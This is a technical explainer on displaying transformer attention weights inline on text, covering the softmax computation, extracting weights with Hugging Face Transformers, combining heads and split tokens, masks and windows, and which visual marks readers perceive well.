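# Showing attention weights inside running text: how to build, read and check a display for comparing words

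## What an inline attention display shows

One word in a paragraph has a red outline, and purple underlines, some dark and some faint, run beneath the others.

This is an inline attention display, which shows numbers from inside a language model on the words of a readable passage. The outlined word is the selected one. Each underline shows an attention weight, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the share of the selected word's attention going to the word above the line. A darker line means a larger share. Clicking on another word changes every underline, because each word has its own set of weights. The red and purple come from *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a tool for people who test models that grade summaries. Other displays use a different mark (the visual feature that shows the weight). *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025)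 compared background colour, text brightness and a small bar under each word.

The weights come from a model design called the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and large language models later used the same design. A transformer turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of steps. Attention is the part of each step that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For example, the pronoun "she" carries little information alone, but attention can add information from the vector at "nurse" or at "doctor" to the vector at "she". The weights record the proportions in which this information is combined. Saying that "she" attends to "nurse" is shorthand for this arithmetic.

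### Tokens, layers and heads

The pieces of text that a model processes are called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so an underline can stop halfway through a word. The splits are not always where a reader would put them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's own inline display, gives the examples of "interpretability", which splits into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776, which splits into "1" and "776". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that a tokenizer usually merges a space into the word that follows, so "Ralph" in mid-sentence may be one token, while "Ralph" straight after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" and "alph".

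A model processes its tokens through successive layers, each containing several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes its own set of attention weights. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many attention studies, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. BERT-Large, a Google model from the same period, has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384 different patterns for the same input, as Vig (2019) points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Patterns from different heads can have little in common. Vig shows one GPT-2 head in which each word attends to the word before it, another that spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier words, and others that pick out list items, verbs or acronyms. How strongly one word attends to another therefore depends on which head, or which combination of heads, the display shows.

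The layer also matters because it affects what the vector at a word contains. In the first layer, the vector represents that word and its position. In later layers, it also contains whatever earlier heads have moved there. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage concerned a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity onto the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. An inline display would correctly have put a dark line under "a", but a reader could not have worked out from the words alone what the line meant.

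### From match scores to weights

Within a head, each token gets two vectors. The query vector describes what the token is looking for, loosely speaking, and the key vector describes what it offers to others. The head compares the query of the selected word with the key of each word it can draw on by taking their dot product, that is, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length gives a match score:

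sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here q is the query of the selected word, kⱼ is the key of attended word j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. In the original transformer d was 64, so it divided the dot product by 8. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products tend to grow with d, and they suspected very large scores left the model with hardly any signal to learn from.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

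wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total, which makes them sum to 1. The second column shows invented scores from one head for the four words "The old dog sleeps", with "sleeps" selected.

| Attended word | Match score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
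|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| old | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| sleeps | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 11.48 | 1.00 |

The display would put a dark line under "dog", a paler one under "old" and hardly anything under the other two words. ("Sleeps" is in the table because a word can attend to itself.) The score for "dog" is twice the score for "old", but its weight is 2.7 times as large, because the ratio of two weights depends on the difference between their scores. A modest difference in scores can therefore be very visible in the display.

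Each weight is a share of the total, so it also depends on the other words' scores. Suppose the sentence becomes "The old dog rarely sleeps", "rarely" gets a score of 2, and the other scores don't change. The weight on "dog" falls from 0.64 to 0.39, although "dog" matches "sleeps" as well as before. The ratio between the weights on "dog" and "old" is still 2.7 to 1. The display is therefore useful for comparing two attended words under one selected word, but comparing a weight in a short sentence with a weight in a long one requires caution.

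A head's shares must also add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no word in the passage is a good match.

### Which way the attention runs

The weight from "sleeps" to "dog" is 0.64. The reverse weight, from "dog" to "sleeps", cannot be inferred from this number because it uses a different query, key and total. In many models the reverse weight is always zero. GPT-2 and other models that generate text from left to right let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Each head sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In BERT, tokens can attend in both directions. A blank space after the selected word may therefore reflect the model's design rather than the meaning of the words.

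Here are all the weights for the four words in a left-to-right model, again with invented numbers. Each row holds the weights from one selected word.

| Selected word | to The | to old | to dog | to sleeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| old | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | – |
| sleeps | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Every row sums to 1, but the columns, which hold the weights each word receives, do not. "The" receives a total of 1.99 and "sleeps" receives 0.03. Much of that gap comes from position alone, because all four words can attend to "The", which can attend only to itself, while only "sleeps" can attend to "sleeps".

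Some tools, such as TokenScope (Esmaeili, 2026), list both the tokens that a selected token attends to and the later tokens that attend to it. TokenScope also computes an "attention mass" for each generated token by adding up the weights from all later tokens and dividing by N − 1, where N is the number of tokens. Late tokens tend to score lower because fewer tokens can attend to them, but the divisor stays the same. In the table above, "dog" gets 0.64 from the only word after it, but its attention mass is 0.64 / 3, or 0.21, which is lower than the 0.33 for "The".

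In HeadVis, until the user points at a word, each token's colour shows the largest weight it gives to any other token. Pressing "t" reverses the direction, so the colour shows the largest weight the token receives. mlxterp's *attention visualization* has a similar switch. The passage looks much the same in either setting, so it is worth checking the direction before interpreting the colours.

### The matrix and the lines

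The last table is a small version of an older display, the matrix, which has a row for each selected word and a column for each attended word, with a number or a shade of colour in each cell. A matrix is the best choice for seeing a whole head's pattern of attention at once. A head that always attends to the previous word makes a diagonal stripe, and a head that puts most of its weight on the first word makes a dark first column. The text is hard to read in a matrix because its words become labels along two edges. A passage of 300 tokens also needs 90,000 cells, about half of them empty in a left-to-right model.

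The other common form draws lines between tokens. In BertViz, the tool that Vig's paper presents, the same tokens appear in two columns, and lines run from the attending tokens on the left to the attended tokens on the right. Heavier lines show larger weights. Selecting one token hides the lines from all the others. A second view shows every head in the model as a thumbnail, so that a user can look through hundreds of them for patterns to view at full size. Lines work well for showing which words a head connects, especially across two sentences. This form is still in use. *DeformAr* (2025), an interface for studying models that find names in text, includes BertViz to compare attention before and after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

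Designers have tried to improve both forms. *Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) draws the weights as arcs above a row of words, which preserves the word order, or as links across a circle, which Wang and colleagues consider clearer for the overall distribution. For single sentences in *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) considered heatmaps but chose lines in the style of BertViz, which they thought more readable for longer sentences. Their main display instead shows what a head does across many texts. It plots the queries and keys from 200 sentences as points in one space, arranged so that a query and a key with a high match score tend to lie close together. None of these displays helps much with a full page of prose. Coscia and colleagues note that earlier graph and matrix displays dealt with inputs of fewer than 256 tokens.

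An inline display shows one row of the attention matrix at a time, as marks on the text. For 300 tokens, it needs at most 300 marks but hides the other 299 rows, so it is a bad way to discover what a head does in general. It is better suited to checking whether a given word attends more to A or to B. For example, Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" in one version and "He" in the other, and found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" while "He" attends more to "doctor". In an inline display, the reader can see this by selecting the pronoun and comparing two underlines in the running text, rather than finding the pronoun's row and two columns in a matrix.

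### Three questions about one difference

Suppose the line under "nurse" looks darker than the line under "doctor". This raises three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

An inline display shows each attention weight as a shade, and the reader has to recover the number from the shade, or at least tell which of two weights is larger. Few experiments have tested whether people can do this. Carvallo and colleagues observe that work on tools like BertViz and AttentionViz rarely evaluates how showing attention inside the text affects readers. Their own study asked five medical experts how helpful the marks were, which does not test whether the experts read the weights accurately.

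*Is the difference unusual?* A weight can be large for reasons unrelated to the passage. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the small GPT-2 on sentences from Wikipedia and found that, on average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads more than 97%. They explain this as the default when nothing else in the sentence is relevant to the head. "Nurse" is also closer to the pronoun than "doctor" is, so a head that gives more weight to nearby words would favour "nurse" whichever pronoun was used. Distance alone cannot explain the result, because the version with "He" differs only in the pronoun and "doctor" gets the larger weight there. However, this comparison covers only one head and one pair of sentences.

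*Does the difference matter to the output?* GPT-2 continued Vig's two prompts as if "She" were the nurse and "He" the doctor. The head's attention fits that pattern, which led Vig to suggest that the model may encode a gender bias. But the small GPT-2 has 143 other heads, and any of them could have carried the same information. The weight also measures only how much of the vector at "nurse" the head passes on, not what that part contains or whether later layers use it. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's outputs at all, and a display can't settle the matter for a given sentence. Finding out requires an intervention, such as replacing "nurse" with another word and measuring whether the continuation changes.

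## Getting one weight per word from the model

The small GPT-2 model computes almost 13 million attention weights for a 300-token passage, and an inline display shows at most 300 of them at a time. To get one weight per word, the designer has to choose a head or a combination of heads, rejoin the words that the tokenizer split, and work out which words have no weight. Any of these steps can change which of two words gets the darker underline.

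### Getting the weights out

The weights exist only while the model is running, so whoever builds the display has to run the model. Companies that offer a model only over the internet generally send back text without attention weights. For models with public parameters, a common tool is Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face. These lines load the small GPT-2 and fetch one row of weights:

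```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2", attn_implementation="eager")
out = model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt"), output_attentions=True)
row = out.attentions[4][0, 9, 17]
```

The last line takes the weights from token 17 in head 9 of layer 4. Python counts from zero, so this is the eighteenth token, the tenth head and the fifth layer. The remaining 0 picks the first text, since the library can process several at once. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* specifies that `out.attentions` contains one block of weights per layer, taken after the softmax, so they need no further conversion.

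The library returns `None` instead of the weights unless the code sets `output_attentions=True`. The code also needs `attn_implementation="eager"`, because the library normally uses a faster method that can return a list with `None` for every layer. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, which covers version 5.12 of the library, gives the default as SDPA, the attention function built into PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes eager as simple matrix multiplication without any optimisation. Calling `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` switches a model that is already loaded.

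The fast methods do the same calculation without writing out the whole matrix. FlashAttention, which is widely used, processes the attended words in blocks. After each block it updates a running total for the softmax and a running output, then discards the block's scores. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that this leaves no weights to return because each weight depends on the final total, which the method has only after the last block. In the earlier example, "The old dog sleeps", with blocks of two words, the total after "The old" is 1.00 + 2.72 = 3.72, so "old" has a provisional share of 0.73. After "dog sleeps", the total is 11.48 and the share of "old" is 0.24, but the method has already discarded the score needed to calculate it.

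*DART* (2026) describes how to recover the weights even so, by computing the scores again and combining them with one stored number per row, the logarithm of the softmax total. In the example that number is 2.44, so the weight on "dog" is exp(2 − 2.44) = 0.64, as before.

An inline display needs very little of the matrix, so recomputing just that part saves memory on long passages. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads. For a passage of 16,384 tokens, its full set of weights would take about 550 gigabytes at two bytes each, while one row from one head takes 33 kilobytes. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this approach in robot control, where the eager method is too slow. The fast method runs as usual while a small piece of added code saves the inputs to the attention modules, and a separate calculation then rebuilds the weights for one layer and one head. *Real-Time Visual Attribution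 Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) instead runs standard attention only in the layers that supply the weights and FlashAttention in the others. Code that rebuilds weights has to repeat everything the model does to its queries and keys, including any adjustment for word position, so comparing its results with the eager method's on a short passage is a useful check.

Blum and colleagues changed FlashAttention to export only the weights above a chosen threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens, this increased the average time per generated token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores. A threshold of 0.05 gives at most 20 weights per selected token, because 21 of them would add up to more than 1. Words without an exported weight have weights below 0.05, but not necessarily zero.

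Some models don't fit the standard formula. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, version 5 of the library keeps the eager code in each model's own file, where it can be adapted to that model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, adds a learned extra term to each head's softmax total. This term, called the "sink" in Hugging Face's *gpt oss*, lowers every weight, as adding "rarely" did in "The old dog sleeps". But it belongs to no word in the passage, so the weights on the words sum to less than 1. In MiniMax-Text-01, another model that Hugging Face documents, only every eighth layer uses softmax attention. The other layers use a kind of attention that needs less computation, and they have no softmax weights to display.

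The row is also easy to get wrong. In a left-to-right model, the row for "sleeps" helps predict the next word, so someone who wants to see the attention used to predict "sleeps" should select "dog", the word before it.

### One head or an average

A display can show a single head, or it can combine several. Averaging is the usual way to combine them, and it can give a misleading result. Suppose a selected word can draw on just three words, and two heads give them these invented weights:

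| | dog | ball | park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Larger of the two | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Head A gives "dog" eleven times as much weight as "ball", and head B does the opposite. Averaging the heads gives the two words equal weight, which hides the large difference within each head. It also puts "park" first, although neither head does. Taking the larger of each word's two weights instead puts "park" last. That row also adds up to 1.50, so its numbers are no longer shares of a whole.

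Real models have many more heads, which makes the dilution worse. If one GPT-2 head gives a word 0.90 and the other 143 give it 0, the average is 0.006. *attention*, a small tool by the GitHub user mattneary, averages over every layer and head before it highlights the text. *AttViz*, by Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020), lets the user switch between the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy across heads. They noticed that only a few heads respond to any particular token, which is a reason to look at more than the mean. Unlike the displays described so far, *AttViz* shows on each token the weight that token gives to *itself*, so readers could easily mistake its coloured text for attention from a selected word.

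Averaging over layers may also combine weights that have little to do with one another, because the same word can represent different information in different layers, as the "Ivory Coast" example showed.

Using a single head avoids these problems, but someone has to choose which head to use. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested the 144 heads of BERT-base on grammar. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of which word the first depends on. One head identified the verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Another matched words like "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a fixed-distance rule. Across all grammatical relations, however, the best head was correct only 34.5% of the time, not much better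 than the 26.3% from always choosing the next word.

So a head can be a good choice for one question and useless for another. It is safest to choose the head using other sentences, before looking at the passage of interest, because a search through 144 heads for one that gives "nurse" more weight than "doctor" will probably succeed whatever the passage means. Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier that combined the weights of all the heads with information about the words, and it reached 77%. This works better for the grammatical question, but the classifier outputs the probability of a grammatical link, so a display of its output would not show attention.

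A named head, or a small group of heads chosen in advance, seems a better default for comparing two words than an average over the whole model. An average can still be a useful overview if the reader can expand it to see each head.

### Rejoining split words

The model gives weights to tokens, but readers compare words. When a word is split into several tokens, the method of combining their weights can change how the word ranks, even though the model's output is the same. Suppose the tokenizer splits one word into three pieces with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, while another word is a single token with a weight of 0.08. The split word ranks higher if you add its weights (0.12) but lower if you average them (0.04).

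The tokenizer split about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data, so they had to choose how to combine the weights of a word's pieces. They add up the weights going *to* the pieces and average the weights coming *from* them, so that the attention from each word still sums to 1. In the example, the pieces receive separate portions of one total, and averaging those portions would lose 0.08 of it. When the selected word is split, each piece has its own complete row of weights. Adding three rows would give a total of 3, and averaging them brings it back to 1. If a selected word has two pieces that give "dog" 0.60 and 0.20, the word as a whole gives it 0.40.

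Adding the weights of a word's pieces favors words with more pieces, and unusual words and names tend to have more. If a head spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, each token would get 0.01, and a three-piece word would get 0.03 only because of its spelling. But the sum does correctly show how much of the attention went to the word, which is what a reader is likely to want to know. Showing the number of pieces as well helps keep readers from attributing an effect of the tokenizer to the head.

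Averaging the rows of the selected word's pieces makes less sense in a left-to-right model. Clark and colleagues worked with BERT, where every piece can attend to the whole word. In GPT-2, the first piece of "interpretability" gets its weights before the model has processed "ability". A reasonable alternative is to use only the last piece's row, which also sums to 1 and is the only row that draws on the complete word.

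A program can average the heads and add the weights of a word's pieces in either order and get the same result. If it takes the maximum across heads instead, the order matters. For example, one head might give the two pieces of a word 0.30 and 0.02, and another might give them 0.02 and 0.30. Adding the pieces first gives 0.32 in both heads, so the maximum is 0.32. Taking the maximum for each piece first gives 0.30 twice, which adds up to 0.60.

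A program also needs a rule for where a word ends, such as whether a full stop joins the word before it or stands alone. Hugging Face's *Longformer* documentation describes a tokenizer setting, `trim_offsets`, that leaves the space before a word out of the token's recorded position, so that an underline doesn't start too early.

BERT also adds a marker at the start of a text and a separator at the end, and these hidden tokens can take a large share of the attention. A display that omits them can leave the other weights unchanged, so the visible words sum to less than 1, or rescale those weights to sum to 1. If the hidden tokens take 0.60 and "dog" has 0.24, rescaling changes the weight of "dog" to 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. This preserves the ratios between visible words, but the displayed weights no longer match the model's.

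### Missing weights and zero weights

A word with a tiny weight was available to the head, which gave it next to nothing. A word that the selected word cannot attend to was never in the running. The stored data may contain a zero for both, and for several other things besides:

| In the data | Reason | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The word comes later, in a left-to-right model | None |
| 0 or no entry | The word lies outside the model's window | None |
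| 0 | The computer rounded a very small number down | Tiny, but above zero |
| No entry | The weight fell below an export threshold | Between 0 and the threshold |
| 0 | The library keeps the value in another place | Possibly large |

In exact arithmetic, only a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so very small weights can also become zero. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* reports storing weights in the 16-bit format float16 to halve the memory, with negligible loss of accuracy for its purpose. The smallest positive number in that format is about 0.00000006, and anything less than half of that becomes zero. This happens when a score is roughly 17 below the largest in its row. In the 32-bit format, the gap has to be about 100. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps very small numbers but stores only two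 or three significant digits, so two slightly different weights can become equal.

The value alone therefore can't show whether a word was available. A program should keep a separate true-or-false record for each pair of tokens, taken from the model's mask (the rule for which tokens may attend to which). The display should mark missing weights differently from near-zero ones, whatever colours the designer picks.

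Hugging Face warns that if a programmer registers a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the library skips the mask and its restrictions can silently disappear. Another mistake is to write a mask with 1.0 for allowed tokens and 0.0 for forbidden ones. The library adds these numbers to the scores, so the forbidden tokens keep their scores and the allowed ones gain 1.0. Both mistakes leave positive weights on later words in a left-to-right model, so a simple test is to check that the weights on later words add up to exactly zero.

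### Sliding windows and global tokens

Some models restrict attention to nearby words because the full matrix becomes too large for long texts. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) introduced a model in which each token attends to a window around it. The usual window size in the Transformers library is 512, so a token can attend to the 256 tokens before it, the 256 after it and itself. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each head needs about 2.1 million weights instead of 16.8 million. Coscia and colleagues used Longformer models in iScore, so many words in their display have no weight from the selected word.

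A word with no weight can still have influence. Information from a word 400 tokens away can reach a word in between, and from there move on in the next layer. Beltagy and colleagues give the reach of the top layer as the window size times the number of layers, which is 6,144 tokens for a window of 512 and 12 layers.

The window can differ between layers and heads. In tests on predicting text one character at a time, Beltagy and colleagues got better results when the window grew from 32 characters in the lowest layer to 512 in the highest than when it stayed the same or shrank. They also gave two heads in the higher layers a window with gaps, which reaches further but skips some positions. A word can therefore be within reach of one head and out of reach of another. If a word has a weight of 0.10 in six layers and is out of reach in the other six, its average is 0.05 over all twelve layers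 or 0.10 over the six that can reach it. Averaging over all twelve keeps the row's total at 1, while averaging over the six better shows how much weight the heads give the word when they can reach it.

Other models restrict attention differently. The library has masks for left-to-right windows, which cover only earlier tokens, and for fixed blocks. With blocks, the first word of a block cannot attend to the word directly before it, even though the two may appear side by side on the screen.

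Windows alone would make some tasks difficult, so Longformer also has global tokens. A global token attends to every token in the text, and every token attends to it. For classifying texts, the global token is the marker at the start, and for answering questions, all the tokens of the question are global. The model computes attention from global tokens with a separate set of queries and keys, so clicking on a global word shows weights from a different calculation than clicking on an ordinary word.

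Global tokens also complicate extraction. For each ordinary token, the library returns the weights to the global tokens first, then the weights to the window in text order. With one global token and a window of 512, that makes 514 numbers. Counting from zero, position 0 holds the weight to the global token, position 257 the token's weight to itself, and position 254 the weight to the token three places earlier. If the global token is ten places earlier, position 247 contains a zero and the real weight is in position 0. If the selected token is itself global, its row in `attentions` is all zeros, and the real weights are in a separate output, `global_attentions`. A program that uses only `attentions` could therefore show no attention from a global token, even though it attends to every token.

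### What a display must state

Someone with the same model and passage should be able to get the same numbers. For that, the display or its documentation has to give:

- the exact model and the exact text it processed, including any instructions or markers that the reader doesn't see
- the version of the library, the attention method and the number format, for example "Transformers 5.12, eager, float32"
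- whether the marks show attention from the selected word or attention to it
- the layer and head, and whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1; for a combination, which heads went into it and by what rule
- where words begin and end, how the program merged pieces on each side, and whether it did so before or after combining heads
- which tokens the display hides, and whether it rescaled the remaining weights
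- the size of any window in each layer, any gaps in it, and which tokens are global
- which words had no weight available, how averages treated them, and the threshold below which the program discarded weights

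## Choosing how to mark the words

Readers use an inline display to find the words with large weights and to compare the weights of particular words. Some marks are better for finding and others for comparing. The passage also has to stay readable, which rules out many techniques that work in charts.

*Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) lists the options that are easy to program: coloured text or backgrounds, bold or italic type, underlines of varying colour or thickness, and text size. Another option is the small bars that Carvallo and colleagues put under words. Researchers have tested most of these marks, but usually as emphasis that a word either has or doesn't have, whereas showing attention weights requires a mark with several strengths.

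### Which marks stand out

Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues (2016) ranked nine common ways of highlighting words in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques*. According to Johnson's seminar summary of the paper, 45 people in the first of three online experiments saw 673-word texts with 20 words highlighted at random, and had to find as many of the 20 as they could within a time limit. Each person did this three times with each technique.

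Larger type worked best. Borders and colour also did well, while italics and extra space between letters did badly. Johnson lists some possible reasons. Large letters stick out above the rest of the line, and a border makes a word look bigger. A coloured background may beat coloured letters because it covers more area. Slanted strokes and uneven gaps already occur in ordinary text, so a few more are easy to miss. Underlining was one of the weaker techniques, and the guidelines pair it with larger type for cases where one feature should be much more noticeable than the other.

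The other two experiments tested pairs of techniques in the same text. In one, 30 people had to pick out words marked with one technique while ignoring words marked with the other or with both. In the other, 24 people had to find only the words marked with both. Some pairs interfered with each other considerably. This matters for an inline display, which needs one mark for the selected word and another for the weights. Based on these results, the red outline and purple underlines in iScore look like a sensible pair, since a border is easy to spot and an underline is less prominent.

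Strobelt and colleagues tested only highlights that were either on or off, and in their first experiment only 3% of the words were highlighted. An attention display could put some colour under every word. The handbook *Universal Principles of Design*, in an excerpt published by O'Reilly, recommends highlighting no more than 10% of what is visible, because the effect weakens as more is highlighted. That would be 30 words in a 300-word passage. A display can mark more words if most of the marks are very faint, but readers then have to notice differences in strength, which the experiments did not test.

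### Underlines

The main advantage of an underline is that it doesn't change the letters. Gagl (2016), in *Blue hypertext is a perfect design decision*, tracked the eyes of 40 students reading German sentences. Each sentence contained a five-letter target word in black or blue, with or without an underline. Neither the colour nor the underline measurably slowed the first reading of the word. Readers returned to marked words more often, and underlining a black word increased the total time spent looking at it by about 5%. That is a small increase for one word per sentence, but the experiment didn't test paragraphs with dozens of underlines.

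Underlines also did well in a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025). The students rated six kinds of emphasis for how easy they made the text to follow. Coloured letters averaged 4.46, underlines 4.04, coloured backgrounds 3.96 and bold type 1.88. The students also found underlines less distracting than coloured backgrounds or larger type.

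None of these studies counted how many shades of underline a reader can tell apart. ColorBrewer, a widely used collection of map colours, has at most nine shades in its single-colour scales, and those are for regions much larger than an underline. A thin line probably supports fewer. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026) tested marks of varying strength on objects in augmented reality, where graphics appear over a view of the real world. Participants rated outlines as less intuitive than marks inside or beside the object, and the researchers suspected that a thin outline has too little visible area to show changes in strength. An underline two pixels high would have the same problem. Three or four clearly different shades seem a cautious choice until someone tests this on text.

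Thickness is the other way to vary an underline. On an ordinary screen, a line can be perhaps one to four pixels thick before the text starts to look crowded, which gives four levels. Sharper screens allow smaller steps, but these are harder to see. Thickness has a clear advantage over hue for colour-blind readers, though a scale that runs from light to dark in a single colour also works for most of them. In *Uncertain Pointer*, marks that varied in size led to fewer errors than marks that varied in colour or opacity. This is weak evidence for varying the thickness of underlines, because the marks were on objects, not words.

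Underlines have several meanings on a screen. Web browsers traditionally underline links in blue and visited links in purple, so a purple underline like iScore's could look like a visited link. Keele University's *Bold, underline, justified text and italics* tells its web authors not to underline at all, because readers expect a link. Typography for Lawyers warns that underlining can be confused with tracked changes, since word processors underline inserted text. A wavy red line usually means a spelling error. A straight orange or green line, with a legend, avoids the worst of these confusions. If clicking on a word selects it, looking like a link is partly appropriate, but readers may not realise that words without an underline are clickable too.

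#### Longer words get more colour

An underline normally runs the full width of its word, so a longer word gets more colour at the same weight. Suppose every letter is 8 pixels wide and every underline is 2 pixels high. The line under "dog" covers 24 × 2 = 48 square pixels, and the line under "interpretability" covers 128 × 2 = 256, more than five times as much, even if both words have a weight of 0.30. Only the shade shows the weight, but readers also see the length. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that word length affected how people judged coloured words, and considered as an alternative a separate bar chart, where a word's length doesn't affect the size of its bar.

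Varying the thickness of the underline makes this worse, because the amount of colour is then supposed to show the weight. With the same 8-pixel-wide letters, the thickest line, at 4 pixels, covers 96 pixels under "dog", while the thinnest, at 1 pixel, covers 128 under "interpretability".

One solution is to give every word a line of the same length, say 16 pixels, centred under the word. The line would stick out slightly on both sides of "a" and cover only the middle of "interpretability". It would also look less like a link. But it would no longer show where a word or token begins and ends, so the display would need another way to show how the tokenizer split the text.

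### Background colour and text brightness

A background covers perhaps ten times the area of a thin underline, so its shade is easier to see, but a dark background makes black text hard to read. Brath and Banissi, in *Font attributes enrich knowledge maps and information retrieval*, give the example of search results that show blue words on purple. With black text, the scale has to stop at a medium tint, which leaves fewer usable shades than the same colour would offer on a map. White letters on the darkest backgrounds would extend the scale, but the switch from black to white would look like a jump in the weight. Readers may also mistake a coloured background for a search result, selected text or someone's highlighting.

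Highlighting also changes how people read. In *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements*, Huth, Koch and colleagues (2024) gave 12 people short texts about animals, either plain or with about half the facts highlighted or marked with icons. Participants spent a larger share of their reading time looking at highlighted words than at icons, and they felt more rushed with highlights than with icons or plain text. They answered about 40% of the questions about the texts correctly with highlights and 50% with icons. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that highlighting helped participants remember the texts.

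Varying the brightness of the text adds no marks to the page, but it fades most of the passage. If "dog" has a weight of 0.64 and 40 other words share the rest, almost everything except "dog" turns pale. Gagl cites an earlier eye-tracking study by Fitzsimmons, Weal and Drieghe, in which grey words slowed reading but words in other colours did not. Grey words probably slowed reading because they contrast less with the page.

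Fading words can help readers when it follows the grammar. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) presents a tool that greys out the less important parts of each sentence so that the remaining dark words still form a grammatical sentence. In a study with 18 people, participants completed reading comprehension tasks more efficiently with the tool, and they strongly preferred it to a version that faded words by how common they are. The words with the most attention may not form a sentence, since a head may put most of its weight on a comma and two adjectives. Fading words by attention is therefore closer to the version that readers liked less.

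Grey text also often means "unavailable" in software. That is misleading for a word whose weight is tiny but not missing.

### Font weight, size, slant and spacing

Modern variable fonts let a program adjust the shape of letters in small steps. Lang and Nacenta's *Perception of letter glyph parameters for InfoTypography* measured the smallest noticeable differences for seven such adjustments. The most useful numbers for choosing levels come from *How Effective are Uni- and Multivariate Typographic Encodings?* by Bäuerle, Brath and El-Assady (2022). They had 16 people sort short pieces of text into groups by boldness, slant or letter spacing, at three font sizes. They then varied the gap between levels to find the smallest gap at which people could still sort the text.

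| Feature | Range tested | Usable step | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness, type under 20 pixels | 1 to 1,000 | about 300 | 4 |
| Boldness, type of 20 pixels or more | 1 to 1,000 | about 100 | up to 10 |
| Slant | −45° to 45° | about 15° | up to 7 |
| Letter spacing | 0 to 10 mm | 0.9 mm | up to 11 |

Spacing does best only because its range is so wide. The study's smallest type was 2.5 mm high, so a 10 mm gap between letters would be four times its height. If a designer allows at most 1 mm, only two levels remain. Slant is also limited, because most fonts lean by no more than 20°, which leaves upright and one slanted level. The four levels of boldness can still be told apart at the size of ordinary body text, but the participants sorted separate snippets that they could place side by side. Comparing two words in different lines of a paragraph is probably harder.

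Boldness also combined best with other features. Varying slant at the same time did not increase errors in judging boldness, but varying spacing increased errors in judging slant by 3,580%. It therefore makes sense to use one typographic feature at a time, and to add boldness if a second is needed.

Bold type can make text harder to read. *Investigating typographic differentiation* reports that, in experiments, alternating between normal words and bold or widened ones could make letters harder to identify, while italics had no such effect. Readers also take bold words as the author's emphasis, which is wrong if the bold shows a model's attention weights.

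Size is a poor choice in running text, although it came first in Strobelt and colleagues' ranking. *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* notes that text of varying size is often hard to read. *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, by Alexander, Chang and colleagues, reports 12 online experiments with a total of 301 people. Most of the experiments asked participants which of two words in a word cloud was in larger type. People generally did better than conventional wisdom suggested, but many were much less accurate when the word in smaller type was wider. Coloured boxes sized to match the data improved accuracy even in the hardest cases.

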